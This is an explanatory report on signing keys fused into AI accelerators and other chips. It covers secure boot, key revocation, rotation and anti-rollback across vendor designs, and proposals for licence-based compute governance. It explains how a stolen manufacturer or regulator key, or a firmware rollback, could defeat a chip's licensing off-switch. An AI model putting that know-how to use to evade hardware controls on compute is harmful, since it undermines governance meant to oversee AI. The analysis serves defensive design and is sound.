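# Replacing compromised keys burned into AI chips: revocation, rotation and rollback protection

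## What is a fused key, and what would it control on an AI chip?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Like a phone or a laptop, it starts by running firmware, the low-level software that sets up the hardware before any user's program runs. Manufacturers commonly make the chip accept only firmware that carries their digital signature. The chip checks that signature against a fused key, a reference stored in a part of the silicon that no later software can rewrite. On accelerators sold now, the fused key determines whose firmware runs. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed also using such keys to control whether the chip may compute at all.

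### Keys, signatures and hashes

A digital signature relies on a pair of numbers generated together, called the private key and the public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. The public key can only check signatures, so anyone may have a copy. The check fails if even one bit of a signed message has changed, and no known method on existing computers recovers the private key from the public one. A large quantum computer might be able to do so for the signature schemes now in common use, so some newer designs add quantum-resistant ones. This suits chip makers because the chip can check signatures without holding a secret, so an attacker who takes it apart and reads out the public key learns nothing useful. The attacker would need the private key, which its owner usually keeps in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request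 and never reveals the key.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same hash. Chip makers use hashes to save space. In NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide for Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots, a single 64-byte field holds a hash of the hashes of sixteen public keys. Sixteen 3,072-bit RSA keys would take up 6,144 bytes in full. The full public key is stored with the firmware in ordinary flash memory. Someone could replace it there, but the substitute would have a different hash, so the chip would reject it.

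The hash goes into fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In NVIDIA's example, a field that holds the value 1 can later become 3 or 5, but never 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0. The manufacturer or its customer burns the fuses after the chip is fabricated, so two chips of the same model can hold different keys. The boot ROM, which is the first code a chip runs, is part of the circuit pattern, so it is identical in every chip made from that pattern and changing it means making new chips. The *Secure Boot* documentation for OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, gives this as the reason for keeping the ROM as simple as possible.

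### From power-on to running firmware

The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification that cloud companies and their suppliers wrote for data-centre equipment, sets out the usual sequence:

1. Power arrives and the processor starts executing the boot ROM. No other code has run yet.

2. The ROM copies the first piece of firmware, along with the signer's public key, from flash into memory inside the chip. Copying first matters, because otherwise someone could swap the firmware between the check and the moment of use.

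3. The ROM hashes that public key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.

4. If the two match, the ROM uses the public key to check the signature on the firmware. If they differ, it tries the next boot source, logs the failure and looks for a way to recover.

5. Only after a successful check does the firmware run. It then checks the next piece of software in the same way, and so on upwards.

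This process is called secure boot. Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, works the same way. In the code that the CHIPS Alliance publishes, the ROM hashes the public keys supplied with the firmware, and the boot fails if the result does not match the value in the fuses. The part of the boot chain anchored in fuses can be short. On NVIDIA's Jetson modules, it ends at the bootloader, and later stages use a separate set of keys.

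A key whose public half, or a hash of it, is stored in fuses or boot ROM is a root key, because no higher key authenticates it. Good practice is to use it rarely. The Open Compute Project recommends that the root key sign only a list of other keys, which then sign the firmware. The root key's private half can stay offline while the working keys are kept where the engineers who build releases can use them more easily, and the manufacturer can retire a working key by signing a new list. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), car makers use a similar arrangement because a thief with a signing key can produce malicious firmware that every vehicle in the fleet accepts as genuine.

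The root is made unchangeable, even though that is awkward when something goes wrong, because anything that can change it can defeat every check above it. If ordinary firmware could rewrite the hash, an attacker could exploit one bug in that firmware to install their own key, and the chip would then accept the attacker's software as valid. The Open Compute Project therefore requires the mechanism that protects changeable code to be immutable. In the same document, it also requires some way to revoke or replace the keys, and this must not become a way to steal the device. Both requirements are reasonable, but meeting one makes it harder to meet the other.

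### The licence and the two keys behind it

So far the key controls only firmware. Proposals such as *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would extend its use to governance. Under the paper's "operating licence", a security module on the chip would stop it from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed a digital permission. Researchers at RAND, another American policy institute, called a similar scheme offline licensing, and in their version an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain features of a processor.

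*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most concrete early design, which was meant to reach chips already sold through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it permits, the identity of the one chip it is for, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is just under seven days of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU.

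After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence and applies four tests. The chip identity in the licence must match its own. The licence number must be higher than that of any licence it has used before, which requires a counter the owner cannot decrease. The allowance of cycles must be a sensible value, so a negative number fails. The signature must verify against the regulator's public key. If the licence passes all four tests, the chip records the licence number as used, adds the cycles to its remaining allowance and works normally while counting down. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it performs no computation and reports that it needs one.

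The scheme doesn't require an internet connection, since the owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand. The regulator can stop a stolen chip without sending an "off" signal, by issuing no further licences for it and waiting for the existing ones to run out.

This report calls the regulator's private key a governance key. Its signatures determine whether a chip may run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for collective control over AI agents that also relies on signed compute licences, concludes that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governance authority. It therefore treats custody of the key as a founding assumption, not an implementation detail.

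For Petrie's design that is only half right, because of where the regulator's public key sits. It is a value inside the firmware, and what keeps a chip owner from editing it is the manufacturer's signature on that firmware. The chain therefore runs from the fuses to the manufacturer's key, from there to the firmware, and from the firmware to the regulator's key and the licence. Two private keys stand behind it, and either one is enough to defeat the scheme:

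- Someone with the regulator's key can write licences for any chip and any number of cycles, and the chips will accept them as genuine.

- Someone with the manufacturer's firmware signing key needs no licences. That person can sign firmware that leaves out the licence check, or that contains a different "regulator's" public key.

Petrie names both dangers and adds that an employee of the manufacturer could insert a backdoor without any theft. The proposed safeguard for licences is to require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, but this does not protect the manufacturer's key. Petrie also argues that chip makers should not decide on licences, since a company might hesitate to refuse its own customers. Separating the roles is a sound organisational arrangement, but the cryptography does not enforce it, because the manufacturer's key can replace the regulator's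 key and the regulator has no power over the manufacturer's.

The full scheme remains a proposal. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty such mechanisms by readiness. Ansari rated licence checks built on the security features of existing chips "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no basic research. Ansari classed versions that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips, along with off-switches in the silicon itself, as plausible ideas without a working prototype. The lower half of the chain already exists. Ansari describes NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, as having keys fused in at manufacture and a secure boot that verifies signed firmware.

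### Where a governance key could live

Firmware is one of four places for the public half of a governance key. From the easiest to replace to the hardest, they are:

1. Updatable firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design. The new public key arrives in an ordinary signed update, provided that the manufacturer's own key is sound and the owner installs the update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the same arrangement between states, with the other party to a treaty possibly holding the private key. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-resistant processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, an update needs approval from a set number of parties out of a larger group, and it can itself change who approves the next one.

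2. A revocable key slot in fuses. The manufacturer provides for several root keys at the factory, and burning another fuse retires one of them. The cost in fuses is small: one byte can cancel eight keys, by the Open Compute Project's count. But the spares must exist beforehand. NVIDIA tells Jetson Thor customers to generate every key pair they might ever want before they burn the hash, because that one hash covers the whole list.

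3. The last key slot. A chip with no valid root key would accept no firmware and would be bricked, that is, permanently unable to start. The Open Compute Project therefore allows revocation only while another valid key remains, and the final one stays valid for good. On Jetson Thor the first fifteen keys are revocable and the sixteenth is not.

4. Boot ROM, or other logic fixed in the circuit pattern. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose this for a later design, which scatters thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which shuts off a piece of essential logic unless it receives a fresh licence. Hardwiring the public key rules out mistakes or mischief when someone programs fuses after manufacture. It also rules out replacement.

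*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of offline licensing that stores the licence provider's public key in "unmodifiable memory". Petrie's version keeps the key in firmware, where a manufacturer's update can replace it. Unmodifiable memory prevents both attackers and the regulator from replacing the key this way, so if the matching private key leaks, the only remedy left is new hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that replacing AI chips with flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive units. Petrie suggests limiting the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one stolen key unlocks only one batch.

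A key high on this list is only as safe as the keys below it. The regulator's key in firmware is easy to replace because a root key in fuses still works and can authenticate the replacement.

### Revocation, rotation and anti-rollback

Revocation makes a chip permanently reject a key or signed item that it used to accept. Rotation moves a chip from one key to another, whether or not anything has gone wrong with the first. Anti-rollback makes a chip refuse firmware older than a set minimum version, even if the firmware's signature is valid.

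If the regulator's key leaks under Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer rotates it by shipping version 2 of the firmware with a new regulator's public key. But an owner who holds the stolen key can then reinstall version 1, whose signature is still valid because the manufacturer's key never leaked. Version 1 still accepts licences forged with the stolen key. To prevent the reinstall, the chip also has to raise its minimum firmware version to 2, which is called anti-rollback. The regulator will want proof that the chip has done so, and Petrie suggests attestation, a report on the chip's own state signed with a private key unique to the chip.

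If the manufacturer's signing key leaks, raising the minimum version no longer helps, because the thief can sign new firmware and give it any version number. The chip must instead stop accepting the key, which is called revocation. Revocation invalidates everything the key ever signed, including good releases, so the manufacturer must first have firmware signed with another key in place. The Open Compute Project requires separate fuses for revocation and for the minimum version.

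A regulator that declines to renew a licence does none of these things. The chip still accepts the key, and the old licence expires without being withdrawn.

### Stolen, lost or misused

Petrie treats theft and destruction of licence-signing keys as separate attacks. A thief can issue unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch. Someone who destroys every copy of the key permanently disables the chips once the last licence runs out, because nobody can sign another. The obvious defences conflict, because keeping backups in several countries protects against loss but creates more copies to steal.

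Replacing a lost key is also less urgent than replacing a stolen one, because nobody is forging signatures. But a lost key can't sign the message that hands over to a new key, so another key that the chip already accepts has to sign it. If the regulator loses its key under the 2024 design, the manufacturer can ship a new public key in a firmware update. If the manufacturer loses its firmware signing key and has no root key in reserve, the chips keep running but can never take another update, so the regulator's public key can't be replaced either.

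A key is misused when its rightful holder signs something it should not, or withholds a signature it should give. The chip cannot detect this, because a signature or its absence looks the same whatever the holder's motive. Outsiders may also struggle to detect misuse. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that showing a party's signature is enough to prove that it signed an update, but proving that it did not sign one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. Rotating the key does not solve the problem if the same party holds the new one.

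Requiring several signers helps protect against both theft and loss of keys. If nine regulators each hold a key and any six must sign, a thief needs six keys, and the system still works if three are lost. The scheme protects less well against misuse, because any four regulators can stop every licence by declining to sign.

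## Can a key already burned into a chip be replaced?

Nobody can overwrite a fused root key with a new one. A manufacturer can cancel the key by burning another fuse and switch to a different root key that the chip has held since the factory. How well a chip recovers from a leak therefore depends mostly on provisioning, when the manufacturer or its customer burns the fuses before the chip goes into use.

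### Why a fused key cannot be edited

NVIDIA's Jetson modules store 512-bit key hashes. In a typical hash about 256 of the bits are ones, and none of them can go back to 0. Another key could replace the original only if its own hash had a 1 in all 256 places. The chance of that is about one in 2<sup>256</sup>, so no computer could find such a key by searching. Anyone able to write to the field could still burn extra bits into it, but the result would match no key that anybody holds, and the slot would be unusable.

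Designers therefore lock the keys or hashes after writing them, and leave a small separate area writable so that keys can be cancelled. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes this split for a security chip built to the project's open-source design. The locked area holds four public keys for each of two signature schemes, one conventional and one quantum-resistant. The designers thought a malicious write to this area was unlikely to succeed, but they worried that an attacker might find a value that weakened a key and still passed the chip's error check. The writable area records whether each slot is blank, provisioned or revoked. These states are encoded so that a slot can move forward through them and still pass the error check, which is hard to do when the check bits are fuses too.

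Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* gives the general rule that a device with no network access can only choose among keys provisioned in advance. Networked systems can check a published list of cancelled certificates, but a boot ROM normally runs before any network connection exists.

A key slot left blank for use after a leak holds no key to steal, but an attacker can also fill it. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* (2022) warned customers who did not use signature checking that an adversary could take over the unused feature, boot its own code and lock the owner out, which AMD called a "ransomware" scenario. Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* requires customers of its low-cost wireless microcontrollers to cancel every unused slot before a device leaves the factory. Espressif's bootloader cancels them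 automatically if it enables secure boot itself.

That precaution can surprise developers. In the forum post *ESP32-S3 secure boot 2 after develoment (new signing key), revoke fuse burnt?*, jldesigns (2024) described inheriting a few dozen Espressif test devices from a colleague who had promised that the signing key could be changed once. The devices held a development key in slot 0, and the revocation fuses for the other two slots were apparently already burnt, which would leave no slot for a replacement key.

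Spare keys add risk because the chip accepts them from the start. A Jetson Orin module boots firmware signed with any unrevoked key, so a thief needs only one of its three private keys, even one the manufacturer has never used. Each spare allows one more recovery but is also another secret to guard. The spares help only if a single intrusion can't take all of them. Espressif recommends generating the keys independently, storing them separately and, where possible, signing with them on different servers. NVIDIA's template for Jetson Thor makes this separation harder, because it names the private key file for every key in one list and the signing tool derives the public keys from those files. A customer who followed it literally would have all sixteen private keys accessible from one machine when computing the hash.

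### How a chip cancels a key

The usual mechanism gives each root key one revocation bit in fuses. The Open Compute Project requires that the instruction to burn a bit arrive in firmware that the chip has already authenticated, and most published designs follow the same course:

1. The manufacturer signs new firmware with a root key that has not leaked. The signed part of the file includes a flag that names the key to cancel.

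2. The chip boots the new firmware and checks its signature in the ordinary way. The old key still works at this point.

3. The boot code, or a command that the signed firmware permits, burns the revocation bit.

4. At every later start, the old hash is still in the fuses, but the ROM ignores it because of the bit beside it.

Some manufacturers separate the instruction to cancel a key from the burning of the fuse that cancels it. On the i.MX943, an embedded processor from the Dutch chip maker NXP, the firmware file carries a mask of the keys to cancel, but no key is cancelled until an engineer sends a separate commit command, as SPSDK's *i.MX943 SRK Revocation Example* shows. Digi, which builds boards around NXP chips, has customers install the new firmware and restart before they burn any fuses, because they can't go back afterwards. On Jetson Orin, changing the revocation flag back to 0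 in a later release does not restore a key that is already cancelled.

Software that could set revocation bits freely could also cancel good keys and disable the chip, so both the signature check and the lock on the fuses matter. OpenTitan requires an early stage of its firmware to block write access before the device owner's code runs. NXP's older chips lock the revocation fuses at each start by default, and *Revoke Secure Boot Keys on i.MX* describes a signing option that leaves them unlocked for firmware meant to revoke a key. That firmware must boot with a different key from the one it cancels.

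### Three keys on Jetson Thor

NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* gives an example in which a customer needs to cancel keys 0, 1 and 5 of the sixteen on a Jetson Thor module. The customer writes the set as a bitmap, a number in which each binary digit stands for one key. Key 0 contributes 1, key 1 contributes 2, and key 5 contributes 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. The sum is 35, which is 100011 in binary and 0x23 in hexadecimal. The customer puts 0x23 in the boot configuration and signs the new bootloader with an uncompromised key. Thirteen keys remain, including keys 2, 3 and 4.

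The chip revokes only keys numbered lower than the active key, which is the one that signed the firmware. For this bitmap, the customer must therefore sign with key 6 or higher, and NVIDIA's instructions for the example go up to key 14. If the customer signs with key 2, 3 or 4, the chip revokes keys 0 and 1 but leaves key 5 working, although the bitmap includes it. NVIDIA says this rule depends on a revocation-policy bit in the fuses, and its simplest sample configuration leaves that bit unburned.

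The ordering limits the damage from some thefts. Someone who steals key 0 can sign firmware that boots but, under this rule, cannot cancel the fifteen keys above it, while someone who steals key 14 could cancel the fourteen below it. It therefore makes sense to use the low-numbered keys first and guard the high-numbered ones most closely.

Thor also keeps two copies of its boot software and will not revoke a key that the inactive copy still uses, so both copies must be updated first. Each update goes to the copy that isn't running, so the module can fall back on the other if the new one fails. If the manufacturer updated one copy and revoked the old key at once, the other copy would still carry a signature from the revoked key, and the fallback would no longer boot.

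An update over the network therefore has to run twice. The first run replaces the inactive copy, and the module restarts from it. The second run replaces the copy that has just become inactive. After another restart, a bootloader stage called MB2 burns the revocation bits. A module that has received only the first update runs the new firmware but still accepts the stolen key, so counting the machines that run the new firmware would overstate how many are safe.

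Espressif handles the same problem differently, because manufacturers can't update the bootloader on its ESP32-C3 chip over the network. They sign the bootloader at the factory with every key the device will need in its lifetime, up to three. After a leak, the manufacturer sends out an application signed with a spare key. The old bootloader starts the new application, which cancels the leaked key only after checking that the bootloader also carries a valid signature from the spare key. If the manufacturer left that signature off at the factory, the check fails, and revoking the leaked key anyway would leave the device unable to start.

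### How many keys manufacturers provide

Published slot counts range from three to sixteen. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) covers Versal, a family of chips that combine processors with reprogrammable circuits. The table compares Versal with the designs above and with two generations of NXP's i.MX processors, whose figures come from *Revoke Secure Boot Keys on i.MX*.

| Design | Root keys | Keys that can be cancelled | What happens at the last key |
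|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | 3 | 2 | It stays valid for good |
| NVIDIA Jetson Thor | 16 | 15 | It stays valid for good |
| AMD Versal | 3 primary keys, plus replaceable secondary keys | 2 safely | A third cancellation leaves the chip unable to boot |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | 4 slots per signature scheme: slot 0 for testing and repair, slots 1–3 for normal use | Every slot has a revoked state | The key documentation gives no rule |
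| Espressif ESP32-C3 | Up to 3 | All | Cancelling every key bricks the device |
| NXP i.MX, older scheme | 4 | 3 | It stays valid for good |
| NXP i.MX, newer scheme | Up to 4 | All | With none left, the board cannot boot |

NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* describes the same three-key arrangement on its industrial IGX Orin platform. Accounts of NXP's chips are less consistent. Digi tells customers they cannot revoke the last of the four keys, which would fit the older scheme but not the newer one.

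Thor has five times as many keys as Orin but needs less fuse space for them. Orin stores three separate 64-byte hashes, 192 bytes in all, and customers must burn all three at provisioning if they want to be able to revoke keys. Thor stores one 64-byte hash that covers the whole list. Hashing also means that quantum-resistant spare keys need not take up more fuse space, because their hashes can be the same length as those of conventional keys. Microchip lists the public key for one quantum-resistant scheme, ML-DSA-87, at 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for a conventional elliptic-curve key.

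The types of keys matter as well as their number. All three Orin keys must be of the same type and strength, so a mathematical break in that signature scheme would compromise all three at once. Thor's list can mix types, and so can Versal's three slots, according to AMD's *Asymmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (A-HWRoT) (Authentication Required)* (2021). If one scheme were broken, a manufacturer with mixed keys could cancel the affected keys and use the others.

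Some manufacturers publish much less about replacing keys. Qualcomm's *Secure Boot and Image Authentication* (2019) describes phone chips that check a root certificate against a hash in fuses or ROM. Qualcomm and the phone maker can each have a root, and where firmware needs both signatures, neither can sign for the other. The paper doesn't describe a procedure for replacing either root. Qualcomm may still have one, since chip makers often keep such details confidential. AMD, for example, releases its full Versal security manual only under a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Secure Boot Flow* (2026).

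### The last key

However many keys a chip starts with, its designers have to decide whether the manufacturer can revoke the last one. If not, anyone who steals that key can sign new firmware for as long as the chips exist. If so, revoking it stops the thief, but the chip then accepts no firmware.

NVIDIA keeps the last key permanently valid, which is a risk from a chip's first day because a Thor module accepts firmware signed with any of its sixteen keys. If key 15, the last one, leaks from a new fleet, the manufacturer can revoke the other fifteen, but the module will still accept firmware signed with the leaked key. The irrevocable key is best stored offline and left unused until the others have been revoked.

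On AMD's Versal chips, by contrast, a third revocation leaves the chip permanently unable to boot. The owner can't rescue it by turning off signature checks, because AMD provides no way to do so once they are on. Espressif's chips have an optional "aggressive" revocation setting, which cancels a key as soon as a signature check against it fails, without waiting for an instruction from the manufacturer. Espressif describes the setting as strongly resistant to physical attack, but warns that it could brick the device if every key fails a check.

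Whether a chip should allow its last key to be revoked depends on whether a compromised key is worse than a dead chip. A cloud company whose last key has leaked can restrict who reaches the machine and plan to replace it, so it may well prefer to keep the server running. A regulator relying on the same key to limit what a chip may do might prefer the dead chip. But if a chip allows its last key to be revoked, whoever controls the last revocation bit can permanently disable it.

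A root that its owner can rewrite would avoid the dilemma. *Revocation and Updating of Compromised Root of Trust (ROT)* (Singhal, 2018), a patent application, proposes keeping the reference value in write-restricted memory instead of one-time fuses. The device would replace the value during start-up only if an indicator that cannot be set remotely showed that a person was physically present. This keeps out remote attackers but requires someone to visit every machine. It would be much less useful for a governance key, because the person with physical access to the chip is usually the owner the key is meant to constrain.

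### Keys that can be replaced

Most manufacturers who plan for leaks put another layer of keys between the root and the firmware. On Versal, the fuses hold hashes of three primary keys. Primary keys authenticate secondary keys, which sign the software. The secondary key is shipped with the firmware and has no slot of its own in the fuses, so the manufacturer can create a new one years after the chip was made, and the chip can accept it.

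The fuses still have to record which secondary keys have been revoked. Each secondary key carries a number from 0 to 255, and Versal has 256 revocation bits, one for each number. If key 32 leaks, the manufacturer signs a replacement with a different number and burns bit 32. AMD counts 255 such revocations, enough for one a month for just over 21 years, while the three primary key slots allow two.

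Different pieces of software can use different secondary keys. In AMD's example, a platform loader is signed with one key and an application with another, so a leak from the application team need not compromise the loader. AMD's *User eFUSE Support with Enhanced RSA Key Revocation* describes a feature that lets the manufacturer cancel only the secondary keys of one software partition. Manufacturers need to track key numbers carefully, though. AMD's *Revocation* (2022) warns that two boot modes share the same revocation fuses, so cancelling a key in one mode can cancel a secondary key in the other.

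The Open Compute Project describes an equivalent scheme that uses a signed list of keys, called a key manifest. Each manifest has a number, which the ROM compares with a count stored in fuses. When the chip authenticates a manifest whose number is one higher than the count, it burns the next fuse, which retires the previous manifest. The count can rise by only one at a time, so one badly numbered manifest cannot use up all the fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance documentation, Caliptra, the open-source block for data-centre chips, also pairs a fused hash with revocation masks.

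A second layer of keys helps only if the chip can reject the old intermediate key. Qualcomm's 2019 paper describes a chain of two or three certificates, which lets the root key stay offline. It also describes version numbers that block old firmware, but no fuse that cancels a certificate. Without such a fuse, someone who stole a lower certificate's private key could keep using the old chain, because every signature in it would still verify.

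Secondary keys make the last-key problem less likely, because the keys engineers use every week are no longer the ones in the fuses. But a thief with a Versal primary key can still approve new secondary keys under any number not yet cancelled, so burning the bits that cancel secondary keys wouldn't help. The manufacturer would have to revoke the primary key, which it can safely do only twice.

### What the Open Compute Project requires

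The Open Compute Project specification distinguishes requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations. It requires devices to have some way to revoke or replace keys, and to keep the last key valid so that they stay usable. A failed signature check must not leave a device unrecoverable, but every recovery route must also check signatures.

The Open Compute Project recommends fuse space for more than one root key but does not require it. A chip with a single root key and a replaceable manifest beneath it could apparently comply, and its buyer would have no remedy if that root key leaked. The project also recommends activating the new key and revoking the old one in separate steps. It suggests updating backup and recovery firmware during the process, for the same reason that Thor requires two updated copies.

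Signed firmware is allowed to carry an instruction to add a new key, so a design with empty fuses could accept a root key generated after manufacture. To protect against theft of the device, the Open Compute Project recommends preventing an attacker who exploits a firmware bug from programming a new key and revoking the current one. A chip with that safeguard still has a limited number of empty fuses and needs at least one trustworthy key to approve each addition.

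Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a key has been revoked. The specification requires the mechanisms controlling secure boot to be attestable, so that a remote party can check a device's settings. Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats* lists stolen signing keys among the dangers to data-centre equipment and gives revocation combined with attestation as the response.

Two other rules, both from the Open Compute Project, affect who would hold a governance key. Manufacturers may not keep master unlock keys or recovery keys, and control of a device must be able to pass completely to a new owner, for example by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. Cloud companies want this so that suppliers keep no control over hardware the companies have bought, whereas a regulator would want its key to keep working after the sale. The closest the specification comes to allowing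 this is dual signing, in which the chip requires both the manufacturer's and the customer's signatures and neither can override the other. But the customer could then refuse to sign any firmware that replaced the regulator's key.

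## How does the open-source Caliptra design handle vendor and owner keys?

Caliptra lets a chip maker cancel root keys one at a time and lets the chip's buyer require a second signature of its own. It is a small security processor with its own boot ROM and cryptographic hardware, built into larger data-centre chips such as server processors, GPUs and network cards. Its developers publish the circuit design, ROM code and specifications, so outsiders can follow a key from the fuses to the running firmware, which few commercial chips allow.

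Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group under the Linux Foundation, now hosts its code. In version 2.0 of the specification, Open Compute Project (2025) lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. It also calls Caliptra a "committed intercept", meaning a feature planned into a coming product, for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. Nvidia is not listed among these planned users. The statement includes no model names or shipping dates, so it is evidence of intent, not of chips in use. The block adds little area or startup time, taking up about a quarter of a square millimetre and starting in under 200 milliseconds.

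How much Caliptra's keys protect depends on how the chip maker connects it. In "passive" mode, Caliptra checks signatures only on its own firmware. The rest of the chip loads and checks its firmware by other means, and Caliptra records hashes of that firmware. In "subsystem" mode, added in version 2.0, Caliptra also authorises the firmware for the rest of the chip. An accelerator could therefore contain Caliptra and still rely on separate keys for its main firmware.

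### From the fused hash to running firmware

The chip's maker, which the specifications call the vendor, burns one 384-bit hash into fuses during manufacture. The hash covers two lists included with the firmware. The first list holds hashes of up to four conventional elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) public keys. The second holds hashes of quantum-resistant public keys, either up to 32 for the LMS scheme or up to four for ML-DSA.

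The 2.1 ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance sets out the checks at power-on:

1. The surrounding chip copies the fuse values into registers that Caliptra can read and locks them. The firmware then arrives in Caliptra's memory.

2. The ROM hashes the two lists and compares the result with the vendor's fused hash.

3. The firmware gives the number of one key from each list and includes both public keys in full. The ROM hashes each key and compares it with the matching entry in the list.

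4. The ROM hashes the owner's public keys, which also come with the firmware, and compares the result with the owner's hash.

5. The ROM looks up the revocation bit for each chosen vendor key. If either bit is 1, the boot fails.

6. The ROM checks four signatures on the firmware's header: an ECC signature and a quantum-resistant signature from the vendor, then the same pair from the owner.

7. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains a hash of each piece of firmware. The ROM verifies the rest of the file by hashing it, and it rejects firmware whose security version number is below the minimum in the fuses.

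Only the header carries signatures, so the ROM makes the same four signature checks however much firmware follows.

### Cancelling a vendor key

Each type of key has its own revocation mask, a row of fuses with one bit per key. The ROM specification gives these sizes:

| Key type | Keys in the vendor's list | Revocation mask | Size of one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC (conventional) | 4 | 4 bits | 96 bytes |
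| LMS (quantum-resistant) | 32 | 32 bits | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA (quantum-resistant) | 4 | 4 bits | 4,627 bytes |

LMS has more keys partly because each one can produce only a limited number of signatures, 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768) in Caliptra's version. An LMS key is a collection of one-time keys, and each signature uses one up. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, recommends generating the 32 keys in several hardware security modules in different parts of the world, so a fire or break-in at one site need not affect them all.

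Because the ROM requires both of the vendor's signatures, a thief who takes one private key still can't produce firmware that boots. Suppose a vendor signs with ECC key 0 and LMS key 0, and the ECC key leaks. The vendor can sign its next release with ECC key 1 and LMS key 0, then burn the first bit of the ECC mask and leave the LMS mask unchanged. If both private keys were on the same server and the thief took both, the vendor has to burn a bit in each mask. After replacing its ECC key three times, the vendor is down to its last one, even though it may still have 28 unused LMS keys.

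The ROM specification describes no exemption for the last key. As specified, the ROM rejects any key whose bit is 1, so a chip with all four ECC bits burnt would have no acceptable ECC key and could not boot. That differs from the Open Compute Project's general rule that the final key must stay valid. The published text leaves the chip maker to decide whether to enforce that rule elsewhere, for example by writing the fuse-burning firmware so that it never sets the fourth bit.

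Switching to a new vendor or owner key takes a full restart of every chip in the fleet. Caliptra supports "hitless" updates, which replace its firmware without a restart, but during one the ROM requires the vendor key numbers and the owner's keys to be the same as at the last full power-on. Newly burnt revocation bits also need a full restart to take effect, because Caliptra reads its fuse values only then.

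At start-up, the ROM records the numbers of the vendor keys it used, the keys themselves and the owner's keys, and these feed into the chip's attestation. It does not record the revocation mask, so an operator checking its fleet after a key change can't tell from this record whether a chip running firmware signed with key 1 would still accept key 0. To show that key 0 has been revoked, later firmware would have to read the mask and report it.

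### The owner's signature

The owner is whoever has bought the chip, typically a cloud company, and it can veto an update by withholding its signature.

The owner's veto works only if the chip can check which keys belong to the owner. The main specification makes the fuses that store a hash of the owner's keys optional. If they hold a hash, the ROM rejects firmware that comes with any other owner keys. If they are blank, the ROM accepts whatever owner keys arrive with the firmware at power-on, checks the signatures against those, and keeps them until the next full restart. Anyone could then generate a pair of keys and sign as the owner. A remote checker could see that the owner's keys had changed, because the attestation covers them.

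The documents differ on when the owner's hash is burned. The main specification's fuse map lists it as programmable in the field, but the map is marked as needing an update. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which gives a reference fuse layout for subsystem mode, places it in the manufacturing stage with the vendor's hashes. A cloud company that orders thousands of chips could ask the vendor to burn its hash at the factory, but someone who buys a single server could not.

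Support for replacing an owner's key inside the fuses looks unfinished. According to the main specification, the fused hash covers a list of owner keys so that the owner can rotate them. But the 2.1 ROM specification has room for only one owner key of each type and describes no revocation check for them, while the Provisioning Guide's layout reserves fuses for revoking them. In subsystem mode, a second controller prepares the fuse values for Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, which covers that controller, leaves revoking or rotating the fused owner hash to a mechanism that each chip maker would have to build.

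### Changing the owner without burning a new key

A fused owner hash ties a chip to one company's keys for life, which is a problem when that company sells its old servers. The Open Compute Project addresses this in a separate specification, Device Ownership Transfer. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes the aim as giving owners control over firmware signing without permanently burning their keys into fuses. Ownership can be temporary or persistent, and the specification includes ways to transfer a chip to a new owner and to recover from lost credentials. The Caliptra project is still building its version, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* lists the transfer command as optional.

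The scheme uses two owner keys defined by the Open Compute Project. The code authentication key checks the owner's firmware. The locking authorization key belongs to whoever locks the choice of code authentication key to the chip. A small file called a blob records that choice. It can sit in ordinary flash memory because it carries a cryptographic checksum that only the chip can compute, using a key derived from its own secret. A forged or edited blob therefore fails the check.

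At power-on, the second controller's ROM decides which owner to give to Caliptra:

- If the chip is locked to an owner and the blob is genuine, the owner's key in the blob overrides the hash in the fuses.

- If the owner has disabled the lock, or nobody has ever set one, the ROM uses the fused hash.

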